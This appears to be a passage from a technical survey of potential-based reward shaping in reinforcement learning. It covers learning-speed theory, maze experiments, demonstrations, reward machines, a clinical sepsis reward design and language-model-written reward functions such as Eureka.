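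Discounting causes a further problem when potentials are large. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 100 to 101 earns a bonus of 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, so the agent loses reward by making progress. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by rescaling the potential Φ to lie between 0 and 1 and replacing it with 32^Φ. Whether progress earns a positive bonus then depends only on the size of the improvement. With γ = 0.95, the bonus is positive for any step that gains more than about 1.5% of the full range.

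### Theories of learning speed

Formal theories of how shaping affects learning speed came after the invariance theorem, and each covers a particular kind of learner. An early one, Laud and DeJong's *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), explains the benefit of shaping through a "reward horizon", which focuses exploration on a critical region, a subset of the task's states. In the corridor with Φ = V*, one step of reward is enough to separate good actions from bad ones, so the agent has no reason to search further ahead.

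An agent doesn't automatically take advantage of this. If it still learns with γ = 0.99, it goes on estimating consequences hundreds of steps away, even when the shaped reward has made them irrelevant. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore shorten the horizon as well. They start from a guess h(s) at the optimal value of each state and choose a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent then trains with

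reward r + (1 − λ)γ · h(s') and discount factor λγ

With λ = 1, this is the original problem. With λ = 0, the agent maximises only its next reward, and the guess stands in for all later rewards. In the corridor with h = V* and λ = 0, a step right from cell 0 earns 0.6561 and a step left earns 0.5905, which are the optimal Q-values.

A poor guess introduces bias. Cheng and colleagues split the agent's shortfall into a part due to imperfect learning, which tends to shrink with the horizon, and a part due to errors in h. If h is within ε of V* everywhere, apart from a constant offset, the second part is at most

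[(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)]² · ε

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, this is about 30ε. The method raises λ towards 1 during training, which gradually removes the dependence on h.

The theory also favours guesses that err on the low side in a consistent way. Cheng and colleagues call h "improvable" if in every state some action has r + γ · (expected h of the next state) at least as high as h(s). The value function of any policy, even a poor one, meets this condition. But an improvable h doesn't always lead to the optimal policy. In one example, a chain of ten states, the value function of a random policy led to the optimal policy at λ = 0.5. The value function of a short-sighted policy did not, even though that policy earned more from the starting state. The random policy's values rose and fell across the chain in the same pattern as V*.

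Cheng and colleagues added their method to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling robots. On a reaching task with sparse reward, the method soon reached the best performance, while SAC performed poorly with or without potential-based shaping. Across the robot tasks, SAC did worse with shaping than with the unmodified reward. The researchers suggest this is because shaping changes the scale of the values, to which SAC is sensitive, and because SAC still plans over the full horizon when it could use a shorter one. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since they tuned its λ schedule for each task but ran shaped SAC with settings tuned for the unshaped reward.

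In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) study how much of the state space an agent can skip. They assume a finite table of states, a known reward between 0 and 1, episodes of fixed length H, and a rough value estimate Ṽ such that V* ≤ βṼ in every state. Suppose β = 1.5 and an action with no immediate reward leads to a state with an estimate of 0.4. That action is worth at most 0.6. If another action is worth 0.7, the agent soon stops taking the first one and visiting any state it can reach only that way.

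Their algorithm uses Ṽ to cap its value estimates and to scale its exploration bonuses. Its regret, the total return it loses compared with an optimal agent, has a leading term that grows over T episodes like

Hβ · max Ṽ · √(remaining states × actions × T)

up to a logarithmic factor. Without shaping, all the states count. In simulations, the gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal on the left, because the estimate ruled out the right half. It was much smaller when the agent started at one end of a corridor and had only one way to go. The result doesn't carry over directly to a potential-based bonus, because here the estimate caps the learner's values and scales exploration bonuses that shrink with experience. It never enters the reward as a difference of potentials.

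Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, set out to predict when ordinary deep reinforcement learning succeeds. They analyse a simple algorithm called GORP. At each point in an episode, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random actions until the end, repeats this m times, and picks the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions to choose from and episodes of T steps, it needs T²Aᴴ steps in total, where

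H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H that finds an optimal policy at least half the time. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, H is about as long as the episode. If every correct action earns 1, H is close to 1, apart from logarithmic terms. H stays close to 1 even if all those rewards arrive together at the end, because random continuations still show which first action was better. This agrees with Vastola and Rajan's finding that rare reward slows learning far more than delay does.

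The theory assumes deterministic environments with a finite set of actions, and it doesn't account for a neural network generalizing from one state to similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on 155 environments, including shortened Atari games, for which they computed complete tables of states. The predicted training time had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual training time of PPO and 0.74 with that of the deep Q-network, counting only environments where the learner succeeded. Bounds from earlier theories did worse.

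The effect of shaping was harder to predict. Across 77 shaped versions of 33 grid worlds, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for the deep Q-network. For an older measure that ignores rewards beyond a planning window, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.70. In theory, if the potential is 0 at every ending, shaping adds the same amount to all of GORP's attempts from a given state, so it doesn't change which action GORP chooses or how many attempts it needs. Any predicted gain must therefore come from nonzero potential when an episode reaches a time limit, or from the bounds used in place of H.

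### The choice of distance in a small maze

The most direct recent test of these issues comes from Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They trained PPO agents on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both, the agent must cross a 9 by 9 grid to the opposite corner within 324 steps. A barrier with a single opening blocks the way. It is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode, and the agent has no memory and sees only a window of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells.

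One potential is −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is its value at the start. Another is −b/B, where b is the length of the shortest path around obstacles and B is its value at the start. The program computes both from the full map, which the agent never sees. Other agents received the task reward alone, a straight-line potential with an extra penalty next to the lava, or a bonus for getting closer with no penalty for moving away. The experiment consisted of 160 runs of 3 million steps each, ten for each combination of task, view and reward. The researchers registered the main comparisons in advance.

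Before the runs, they derived what shaping does to individual steps. This matters for PPO because it judges actions partly from short stretches of an episode, and because their software rescales the rewards. The bonus splits into two parts:

F = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s')

The bracketed term measures progress. With a negative potential and γ = 0.99, the second term is a small reward that grows with distance from the goal, and the agent receives it even when turning on the spot. An agent that stays at its starting distance for 324 steps collects 3.24 from this term, compared with about 0.1 over a successful 20-step episode. These totals are undiscounted; in the discounted return, the rewards cancel as the invariance proof requires.

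Adding 1 to the potential changes the shaping reward for standing still from positive to slightly negative. It also reduces the reward for the step into the goal by 1, which weakens the signal for success.

Because terminal states have a potential of 0, a step into any of them, including lava, earns −Φ(s), which is positive here. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns a straight-line bonus of 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Dying and succeeding bring the same discounted shaping total over the whole episode, so lava never becomes the better choice. But an untrained agent experiences the bonus first, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted more deaths early in training.

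The table gives the average area under the success curve, which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds from the start and 0 for one that never succeeds.

| Task and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

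On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat both the straight-line potential and the task reward alone with both view sizes. Its advantage over the task reward alone was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference on LavaCrossing, and it significantly slowed learning on SimpleCrossing with the small view (p = 0.002).

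The failures explain the advantage. Without shaping, agents soon learned to avoid the lava, and after that they failed mostly by running out of time, in 88% of those cases without ever having crossed the line. They needed help finding the opening, and only the shortest path leads through it. At the end of training with the large view, agents ran out of time before crossing in 23% of episodes with the straight-line potential and 6% with the shortest-path potential. On SimpleCrossing, unshaped agents already did so well that shaping helped little.

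Shaping increased deaths, as predicted. During the first 500,000 steps with the large view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the small view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. The extra penalty near the lava did not improve learning. Policy invariance does not constrain what an agent does while it is still learning, which matters if the agent trains on real equipment.

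None of the 20 agents with the plain bonus learned either task. They went back and forth in almost every episode, like the agent on the bicycle. Moving between two neighbouring cells forever earns about 2 in discounted bonuses, which is more than the task reward for reaching the goal. The plain bonus used the same distance information as the straight-line potential, so the difference in results came from the form of the bonus.

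On SimpleCrossing with the small view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned, and this failure remains unexplained. In those runs, an episode that timed out collected more total reward before discounting than one that reached the goal, so the shaping reward for standing still seemed the likely cause. The researchers then added 1 to the potential, which meant standing still was penalized instead, but two of ten agents still failed. Averaged over all ten, the agents looped about as often as before and learned more slowly than agents without shaping.

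Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other causes, which they did not test. The first is error in the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict returns. Under shaping, the critic has to predict V − Φ. If it did this perfectly, shaping would not change PPO's estimates of which actions are good. But Φ depends on the agent's position on the full map, and places with very different potentials can look identical through a small window. The other possible cause is the software's rescaling of rewards. In their preregistered comparison, the size of the view had no detectable effect on the benefit of shaping, but the confidence intervals were wide. The results come from two small tasks and a single PPO configuration.

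### Dead ends and how to leave them

A shaping reward based on straight-line distance to the goal can trap an agent even when the optimal policy under that reward is correct. If a wall blocks the agent's way, every route to the goal begins by moving away from the goal. An agent that has learned to stand against the wall is at a local optimum, because small changes in its behaviour reduce its reward, although a very different policy would increase it.

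Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Keeping Your Distance* for rewards based directly on distance to the goal. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, their agents settled in local optima both in mazes and in a bit-flipping task that has no walls. Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs the current policy twice from the same start towards the same goal, so the two attempts differ only by chance. If both end near the same spot short of the goal, that spot is probably a local optimum, and the method rewards the agent for ending up elsewhere as well as for making progress. It needs no map, but the program must be able to repeat a start and a goal. Trott and colleagues reported that it solved sparse tasks on which other methods often struggled. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not include it in their comparison.

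A designer who has a map can use shortest-path distance instead of straight-line distance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite work on fast drone flight by Zhang and colleagues (2026), in which no flights at 9 metres per second succeeded with straight-line distance and about 44% succeeded with shortest-path distance. Like most of the earlier evidence for shortest paths, that study did not use the exact potential-based bonus, so it shows the benefit of shortest-path distance but doesn't test potential-based shaping.

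### A running robot

In some tasks, a potential is useful less because it speeds up learning than because the choice of its weight matters little. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. Three extra rewards encouraged an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. They added these rewards directly at every step in one version, turned them into potentials in another, and left them out of a third. Earlier studies in grid worlds and on simple machines had reported that potential-based shaping greatly sped up learning.

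Here the gain in speed was marginal. Over ten runs each, all three versions reached similar scores within 1,000 rounds of training, with the potential-based version slightly ahead. Its variance across runs was 0.95, compared with 1.9 for direct rewards and 2.0 without shaping. The versions differed most clearly when the researchers multiplied the weight of each extra reward by factors from 0.1 to 10. With direct rewards, a large weight made the robot perfect the requested pose at the expense of running. The potential-based version changed much less. The robot trained with it also ran at an average height of 0.64 metres, while the directly rewarded robot kept to 0.60, close to the requested value.

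Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the bonus because learning was unstable with it. Without it, strict policy invariance no longer holds, because the robot receives an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s') at every step. With γ = 0.99 and the weights they used, this extra reward is at most 0.06 per step, while the direct rewards could reach 11. It therefore pulled the robot only very weakly towards the preferred pose, which fits the small effect of changing the weights. The experiment supports using potentials to reduce tuning, but it doesn't test the exact theorem.

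### Sparse first, dense later

All the methods so far offer guidance from the start. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead let the agent explore with only the task reward and add a distance potential later. They took the idea from toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals, and from Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats that had first wandered through a maze without food later learned the route faster than rats rewarded from the beginning.

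Wiewiora's result shows that, for a tabular learner, adding the bonus halfway through training is equivalent to adding the potential Φ to the current Q-values and continuing without a bonus. The agent keeps what it has learned, but a large potential can outweigh it.

Park and colleagues switched after roughly 1/12, 2/12 or 3/12 of the training period and compared the results with no shaping, shaping throughout, and shaping only at the beginning. The table shows average scores over at least six runs for three of their tasks.

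| Reward schedule | Lunar Lander | Robot arm | Playroom maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 142.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Shaping throughout | 139.7 | 64.2 | 18.9 |
| Shaping added after 1/12 | 138.7 | 65.5 | 23.0 |
| Shaping added after 2/12 | 63.4 | 65.7 | 21.9 |
| Shaping added after 3/12 | 168.9 | 94.2 | 25.8 |

In each of these tasks, the best schedule started without shaping and added it later. Starting with shaping and then removing it did worse than the best of these schedules in every task, and on the robot arm it left the agent with a score of 0. But the gain depended on when shaping was added. On the robot arm, two of the three schedules that added it later did no better than shaping throughout, and in Lunar Lander one did far worse, with scores that varied widely between runs. Choosing the best of three schedules after seeing the results also overstates the gain. Park and colleagues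 conclude that the best time to switch is in the first third of training, but they tested no switch after the first quarter.

Their explanation is that early free exploration leads the network to a "wide minimum", a solution that small changes to its parameters hardly affect. The evidence is mixed. A network that has learned nothing can also be insensitive to such changes. On the robot arm, the network trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, yet its sharpness, which measures this sensitivity, was 0.09, compared with 0.61 for the best late-shaped network.

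Another possible weakness of the published algorithm is that it stores each reward as the agent received it. After the switch, a replay buffer therefore mixes moves with and without the bonus, which can distort the comparison between actions, as it did in the corridor. Bahrpeyma lists as unresolved the wider question of how fast a shaping signal can change before it destabilises the learner.

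## What the designer must know about the goal

A potential guides an agent only if it rises towards the goal, and a sparse reward doesn't reveal where the goal is until the agent first succeeds. For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of eleven cells, with the goal at one of the two ends. Until the agent reaches an end, every move gives a reward of 0, whichever end holds the goal. A program that builds a potential only from these rewards must therefore build the same one in both cases. If that potential leads the agent to the right, the agent will find a goal on the right sooner but take longer to find one on the left.

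An agent that flips a coin to choose between left and right needs 80 moves on average to find the goal. An agent that walks to one end and then to the other needs at most 15, and a novelty bonus can encourage this kind of systematic search. To reach the goal in 5 moves every time, the agent needs a potential from someone who knows which end has the goal.

Potentials range from a constant, which contains no information, to the optimal value function V*, which contains the complete solution. Methods between these extremes differ in what the designer must supply.

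| What the designer supplies | How the program uses it | What the agent still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| The goal's location and a distance measure | The potential is minus the distance | Routes around obstacles |
| A map with obstacles | The potential is minus the length of the shortest path | How to move along the path |
| An ordered list of subgoals | The potential rises with each subgoal | How to get from one subgoal to the next |
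| A plan, as a sequence of states | The reward rises along the plan | How to carry out the plan, and where to depart from it |
| Demonstrations | The potential is high near demonstrated moves | What to do where nobody demonstrated anything |
| A formal task description | The potential counts the stages left | Where each stage happens and how to complete it |
| A test of whether a state meets a goal | The agent practises on goals it reached by accident | Everything else |

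The order is only rough, since someone who can't write down a plan for balancing a pole may still be able to demonstrate how to balance one. The step from the first row to the second can matter a great deal. In the lava maze, for example, only the shortest-path potential led agents to the opening.

### Subgoals and plans

Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, use a maze in which an agent collects flags from several rooms and takes them to an exit, where it receives 100 for each flag. The designer describes the rooms, their connections and the flags in STRIPS, a standard language for automated planning, and a planner works out the steps. One part of a plan might be to enter room D and then take flag D. The potential is

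Φ(s) = (number of the plan step that matches s) × ω

where ω sets the scale. The plan doesn't specify which squares to cross, so the agent has to learn that itself. If the agent leaves the plan, it keeps the potential of the last plan state it was in, so that the shaping doesn't discourage exploration.

Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, start from a more detailed plan, a sequence of L states that ends in the goal region. They give up strict policy invariance in exchange for faster learning. The agent receives 1 for every step that ends in the goal region, and for any other step

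½ · (k + 1)/L · exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here k is the number of the nearest plan state, counting from 0, d is the distance to it, and σ sets how far the plan's influence reaches. The reward grows as the agent advances along the plan or moves closer to it. Because the agent keeps this reward when it moves on, the best policy may change. The method preserves only the optimal final volume, Schubert and colleagues' term for the smallest set of states where an optimal agent is certain to be after some finite time. An agent that is optimal under the new reward may take a different route, but it still reaches the goal region and stays there.

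This guarantee requires a large enough discount factor. If the reward outside the goal region never exceeds Δ and an optimal agent needs t₀ steps to get there, then it is enough that

γ > Δ^(1/(t₀ − 1))

With Δ = 0.5 and t₀ = 100, the discount factor γ has to be above 0.993. If the agent can follow the plan so that the reward rises at every step, any discount factor works.

A small example shows why the method might be faster. An agent can move left, move right or grab a flag, and it gets a task reward only for grabbing the flag at the right-hand end. It has made one trip in each direction without grabbing anything, and its current policy is always to go right. If the flag's position has a potential of 0.5, later deductions cancel the bonus for arriving, so the estimated values at the start are the same for both directions. If the agent instead gets a plain reward of 0.5 for being at the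 flag, the estimated value of going right is higher.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to push a box across a table. The researchers made the plan by hand from a model without noise, but the robot's movements were random in 10% of steps, so it couldn't simply execute the plan. They trained 40 agents with each reward. With the relaxed reward, some agents succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes, or 45,000 moves. None of the agents trained with potential-based shaping or the task reward alone did so within 1,500 episodes.

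The potential-based agents may have had an unhelpful setting. Their potential was positive and γ was 0.9, so a step earned a positive bonus only if it raised the potential by more than 11%. Late in a long plan, a single step forward raises it by less than that. However, the researchers tuned the potential's shape and scale separately, and the relaxed reward also did better with PPO and in their other pushing and lifting tasks.

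They also compared the plan with the distance from the box to its target. In an easy version of the task, distance worked best for both kinds of shaping. When the robot first had to move around the box to push it from the other side, the potential based on distance alone failed because it contained no information about that detour.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a record of states and actions, and a program can turn it into a potential without knowing why the demonstrator acted as they did. In the method of Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, the potential of taking action a in state s depends on the most similar state s_d in which the demonstrator took the same action:

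Φ(s, a) = exp(−|s − s_d|²/2σ)

The program first rescales every state variable to between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.2, the potential is 1 in a demonstrated state, about 0.90 at a distance of 0.2 from it, and about 0.54 at a distance of 0.5. The potential is 0 for an action that nobody demonstrated.

On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, learning was much faster with one demonstration of 128 steps than with the task reward alone. Even two well-chosen moves were enough to convey a good policy. The demonstrator was a trained agent that made 5% of its moves at random. These errors began to matter with the longest demonstrations, of up to 4,096 steps, because the potential treats each recorded move separately, including the mistakes. A decision tree trained to imitate the demonstrator averaged out the errors and did better with the longest demonstrations, but worse with short ones.

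Brys and colleagues then used four demonstrators of different quality in a version of Super Mario Bros. The weakest, a poorly trained agent, averaged 962 points. A simple hand-written program averaged 1,250, a person 1,924 and a well-trained agent 2,619. Shaping matched or outperformed the other methods with all four. Imitation alone did worst with the human demonstrations, because the person often paused and acted inconsistently. The task reward let the shaped agents improve on the demonstrations.

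In Mario, the researchers used the potential only as starting values for the table, which can't change the values that Q-learning converges to. In the pole task, they also added the shaping bonus. Because this potential depends on the action, the guarantee then holds only if the agent adds the potential back when it chooses an action, as with other advice about actions. The method also needs tuning, because σ and the potential's scale determine how strongly the demonstrations influence the agent.

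One way to avoid copying individual mistakes is to infer what the demonstrator was aiming for. *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) uses inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward function from several demonstrations, then uses that function as a potential. The designer has to choose the features from which the method builds the reward. In a maze with imperfect human demonstrations, the shaped agent collected a total reward of about −94,000 over training, compared with −152,000 for an unshaped agent. Its first episode was much worse, at −7,973 against −3,730, and the two agents' final performance didn't differ significantly. An earlier paper, *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015), found that inferred rewards can be more resilient to bad demonstrations, while rewards based on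 similarity to single demonstrated moves capture local detail. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) trains a generative model on the demonstrations and uses it as the potential.

### Tasks with several stages

For some tasks, the current state doesn't determine the reward. In one example, an agent in a grid of 108 cells has to fetch coffee and then take it to an office. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the office only if it has already been to a coffee machine, which can't be determined from its position. A reward machine, a small diagram of task stages and the events that lead from one to the next, keeps track of which stage the agent has reached. It can also provide a potential that rises as the task gets closer to completion.

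Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider agents whose sensors make mistakes. Suppose that 2 of the 108 cells have coffee, and that the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. After a single detection, the chance that the agent has found coffee is still only 65%, because the many empty cells produce about half as many false alarms as the coffee cells produce correct detections. The agent therefore keeps a probability for each stage and averages the potential over them. The potential of a stage u is

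Φ(u) = (number of stages) − (fewest transitions from u to completion)

The machine for the coffee task has four stages, which are the start, having coffee, success and failure. The potentials of the first three are 3, 3 and 4. In the paper's worked example, an agent that was certain to be at the start now thinks it equally likely that it has coffee or has succeeded. With γ = 0.9, its bonus is

0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) − 3 = 0.15

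The start and "having coffee" have the same potential because the machine allows for the coffee and the office being in the same cell, where a single event could complete the task from the start. An agent that fetches the coffee therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, the same as for a step on which nothing happens. The number of transitions in the diagram is a poor guide to how hard each one is in the grid.

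Strict policy invariance also requires the potential to be 0 at the end of an episode, but here it isn't. Failure has a potential of minus infinity in the formula and a very low finite potential in practice. If that potential were −100, the agent would lose 93 in shaping reward by failing from the start stage, compared with 1 in task reward, so it might avoid risks worth taking.

Prob-IRM can learn the reward machine, but it needs a list of possible events, sensors with known error rates, and a reliable signal of whether each episode succeeded or failed. A logic program then searches for a simple machine that fits the recorded events. The first machine has no route to success, so it gives no useful guidance, and the agent has to collect its first successes some other way.

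Prob-IRM solved the coffee task about as well as an agent with a hand-written machine, although it took longer. Shaping made learning faster on this task and slightly raised the final return. A method that ignored sensor errors did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. In a harder task, the agent had to visit several places in order with sensors that were 80% reliable. Prob-IRM did well for up to three places, but its performance fell sharply at five. The chance of recording a success without any sensor errors shrinks exponentially with the length of the task.

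### Learning a dense reward from ranked attempts

Self-supervised online reward shaping (SORS) doesn't ask the designer for anything beyond the task reward. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, rank the agent's past attempts by their task return and train a neural network to give a reward for every step, so that better attempts get higher totals. If two attempts have learned returns R₁ and R₂, the network predicts that the first is better with probability

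exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If two attempts have returns of 2 and 0, the predicted probability that the first ranks higher is about 0.88. Training adjusts the network until its predictions agree with the ranking. The agent then learns from the new reward instead of the task reward, and its new attempts go into the next round of ranking.

Memarian and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies if they rank all possible attempts in the same order, provided that actions have predictable results. This may not hold when results depend on chance. Suppose a safe action returns 0.4 and a gamble returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the gamble is better on average. A new reward could raise the safe return to 0.6 without changing the order of the three outcomes, and the safe action would then be better.

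The experiments covered six simulated walking and swimming robots that received their accumulated reward every 20 steps. On all six, SORS learned faster than the same algorithm trained on the delayed reward. On five, it did about as well as an agent that received the original reward at every step. However, these rewards were delayed but not rare, so even early attempts had different scores. Like guidance rewards, SORS can use a first success to assign rewards to many states, but it still needs that success.

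### Working without a designed potential

Goal relabelling, the method of Andrychowicz and colleagues, lets the agent learn before its first success by counting a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever it ended. The designer doesn't need a potential or any knowledge of the route, but must describe a family of goals and supply a test of whether any given state meets any given goal. The corridor's reward isn't enough, because it only tests whether the agent has entered cell 5.

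Contrastive reinforcement learning takes the idea further and uses no rewards. One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a goal. Training brings the two lists closer if the agent later reached that goal in the same episode, and pushes them apart for goals taken from other episodes. The closeness of the lists then serves as a Q-value, so the agent learns its own measure of how reachable a goal is. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a version in which the designer supplies a single target state and no rewards, demonstrations or subgoals.

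*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz et al., 2026) combines this measure with PPO. An action becomes more likely if it brings the target closer than the policy's average action does. The method matched or outperformed PPO with a hand-designed dense reward on 12 of 18 tasks, with ten runs per task, and did significantly better than earlier contrastive methods on 14. However, an earlier method did better on a group of robot control tasks.

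These results show that a designer can often do without a potential, but the agent still receives a description of the goal before reaching it, which a sparse reward does not provide. How much this helps depends on how the program describes states. If it gives each corridor cell an arbitrary code, the networks cannot infer cell 5's location from its code and have no data about the cell until the agent visits it. If the program describes cells by position, the networks may generalise from cells 3 and 4 to cell 5. Someone must also be able to specify the goal state in advance, so the approach suits tasks like moving a box to a target better than tasks like running efficiently.

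### What wrong knowledge costs

Potential-based shaping keeps the right policy optimal even if the designer is mistaken, but the agent may take much longer to find it. Suppose the designer of the six-cell corridor wrongly gives cell 0 a potential of 1 and every other cell a potential of 0. For a Q-learning agent, this is equivalent to starting the table with 1 for both actions in cell 0. After the agent steps back from cell 1 to cell 0, the entry for that step is positive. It shrinks as the agent keeps finding no reward, but it never reaches 0. If the agent hasn't yet tried stepping from cell 1 to cell 2, the entry for that step is still 0, so the agent will only take it by a random action. With ε = 0.1, this happens on average once in twenty visits to cell 1. Without the potential, both entries would be 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer going back.

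The same thing happens with faulty plans. According to Efthymiadis and colleagues, agents with a partly wrong plan learned more slowly in earlier experiments, and sometimes did worse than agents without a plan. In some cases, the agent didn't find the optimal policy within a practical time limit.

One remedy is to let the agent correct the plan. The agent keeps a confidence value for each flag, which is the ratio of episodes in which it found the flag to those in which it didn't. If the value falls below a threshold, the agent searches the whole room where the flag should be. When the designer's knowledge was wrong, agents that could revise it outperformed those that couldn't. The search needs a simulator that can return the agent to an earlier state. The method corrects only the locations of flags, not steps that are missing or in the wrong order.

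If the shaping doesn't preserve the optimal policy, more training may not correct a mistake in it. Suppose a relaxed plan leads to a dead end that gives the agent 0.4 per step, while the real goal gives 1 per step but is 20 steps away through states that give almost no reward. With γ = 0.9, staying in the dead end is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4 and going to the goal is worth 0.9¹⁹ / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 1.35, so a perfect learner would stay in the dead end. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the goal worth about 83 and the dead end 40, which is why the guarantee of Schubert and colleagues depends on the discount factor. They warn that a globally wrong plan could mislead the agent, and suggest combining the method with other ways of exploring.

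### When the stated goal is incomplete

So far, the task reward has matched what the designer wants. In intensive care, researchers often reward a treatment policy according to whether the patient survives. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, argue that good treatment also depends on the quality of recovery and the harm done by the treatment itself. Potential-based shaping can't correct the goal here, just as it couldn't in the boat-racing game.

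Xu and colleagues also argue separately that survival is a poor signal to learn from, because a strong patient may survive bad decisions and a very sick one may die despite good ones. Shaping or redistribution might reduce this noise and delay without changing the goal, so only their first argument requires a different goal.

Their method, medR, removes survival from the reward and uses it to help choose between candidate reward functions, which a language model writes. The reward for one hour of treatment is

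γΦ(s', t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

The potential Φ is higher when important measurements, such as blood pressure, are close to healthy values. It gives less weight to measurements that are many hours old, and it declines over the patient's stay. The term C(a) penalizes the agent for heavy doses.

This looks like potential-based shaping, but there is no task reward underneath. Over a stay of T hours, the rewards add up to

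γᵀΦ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0) − λ · (discounted treatment costs)

The potential at the end of the stay has become the goal. If the designer set it to 0, as policy invariance requires, only the costs would remain and the best policy would be to treat no one. For a stay of a given length, the total depends on the patient's final condition and not on when it improved, so the formula doesn't support Xu and colleagues' claim that the declining potential forces the agent to stabilise patients early. The decline does favour shorter stays that end in good health.

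Some clinical reward functions give reward for every hour in which the patient is stable, so an agent can collect reward by keeping a patient in a safe condition that never improves. A difference of potentials still avoids this common fault because it rewards improvement only once.

The researchers tested medR on hospital records from 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 receiving dialysis. They couldn't try the policies on patients, so they estimated each policy's score by giving more weight to recorded cases in which the clinicians had acted as the policy would. On sepsis, the best version of medR scored −12.4, compared with −45.3 for a policy trained on survival alone and −54.5 for the clinicians. On dialysis, medR and the survival-only policy scored almost the same, at −34.7 and −35.0, with wide margins of error.

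Xu and colleagues calculated these scores with rewards from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so a high score means that a policy fits that model's criteria for good care, not that patients survive or recover. In the sepsis records of patients who survived, medR chose the same action as the clinicians in about 28% of hours, compared with 25% for the survival-only policy. Neither measure can establish that medR's goal represents good treatment better than survival does. A designer who removes an incomplete goal still has to decide what should replace it, and no invariance theorem can show whether that decision is right.

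## Guidance from language and vision models

A person usually builds a potential from a distance, a plan or a list of subgoals. A model pretrained on large amounts of text or images can now supply much of this knowledge, such as the fact that a key opens a door. A language model can write the program that computes the reward. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can judge which of two states is closer to the goal, and a second network can turn many such judgements into a potential. A language model can also split a task into subgoals and so let the agent earn reward for progress through them.

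A pretrained model's errors, like a human designer's, can change what the agent learns to do unless the shaping is exactly potential-based, in which case they only slow training.

### Reward functions written as code

*Eureka* (2023) introduced the approach on a large scale. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions in Python. The program trains an agent with each one, measures how well the agents perform the task, and asks GPT-4 to improve the best function, using a text summary of how training went. It repeats this cycle many times as an evolutionary search. The resulting rewards matched or outperformed those of human experts on every task in one group of simulated robot tasks and on 15 of 20 in a second group. Without the training summaries, the average score on the first group fell by 28.6%. Most of the rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written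 ones, so GPT-4 was not just reproducing familiar formulas.

This search needs a fast simulator because each candidate requires its own training run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests a method that makes only one to four calls to a language model and tries to repair faulty reward functions. In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward functions for MiniGrid tasks. Each function could read the agent's position, what it was carrying and a description of recent events. It could also store information during an episode, which let it give a bonus only once.

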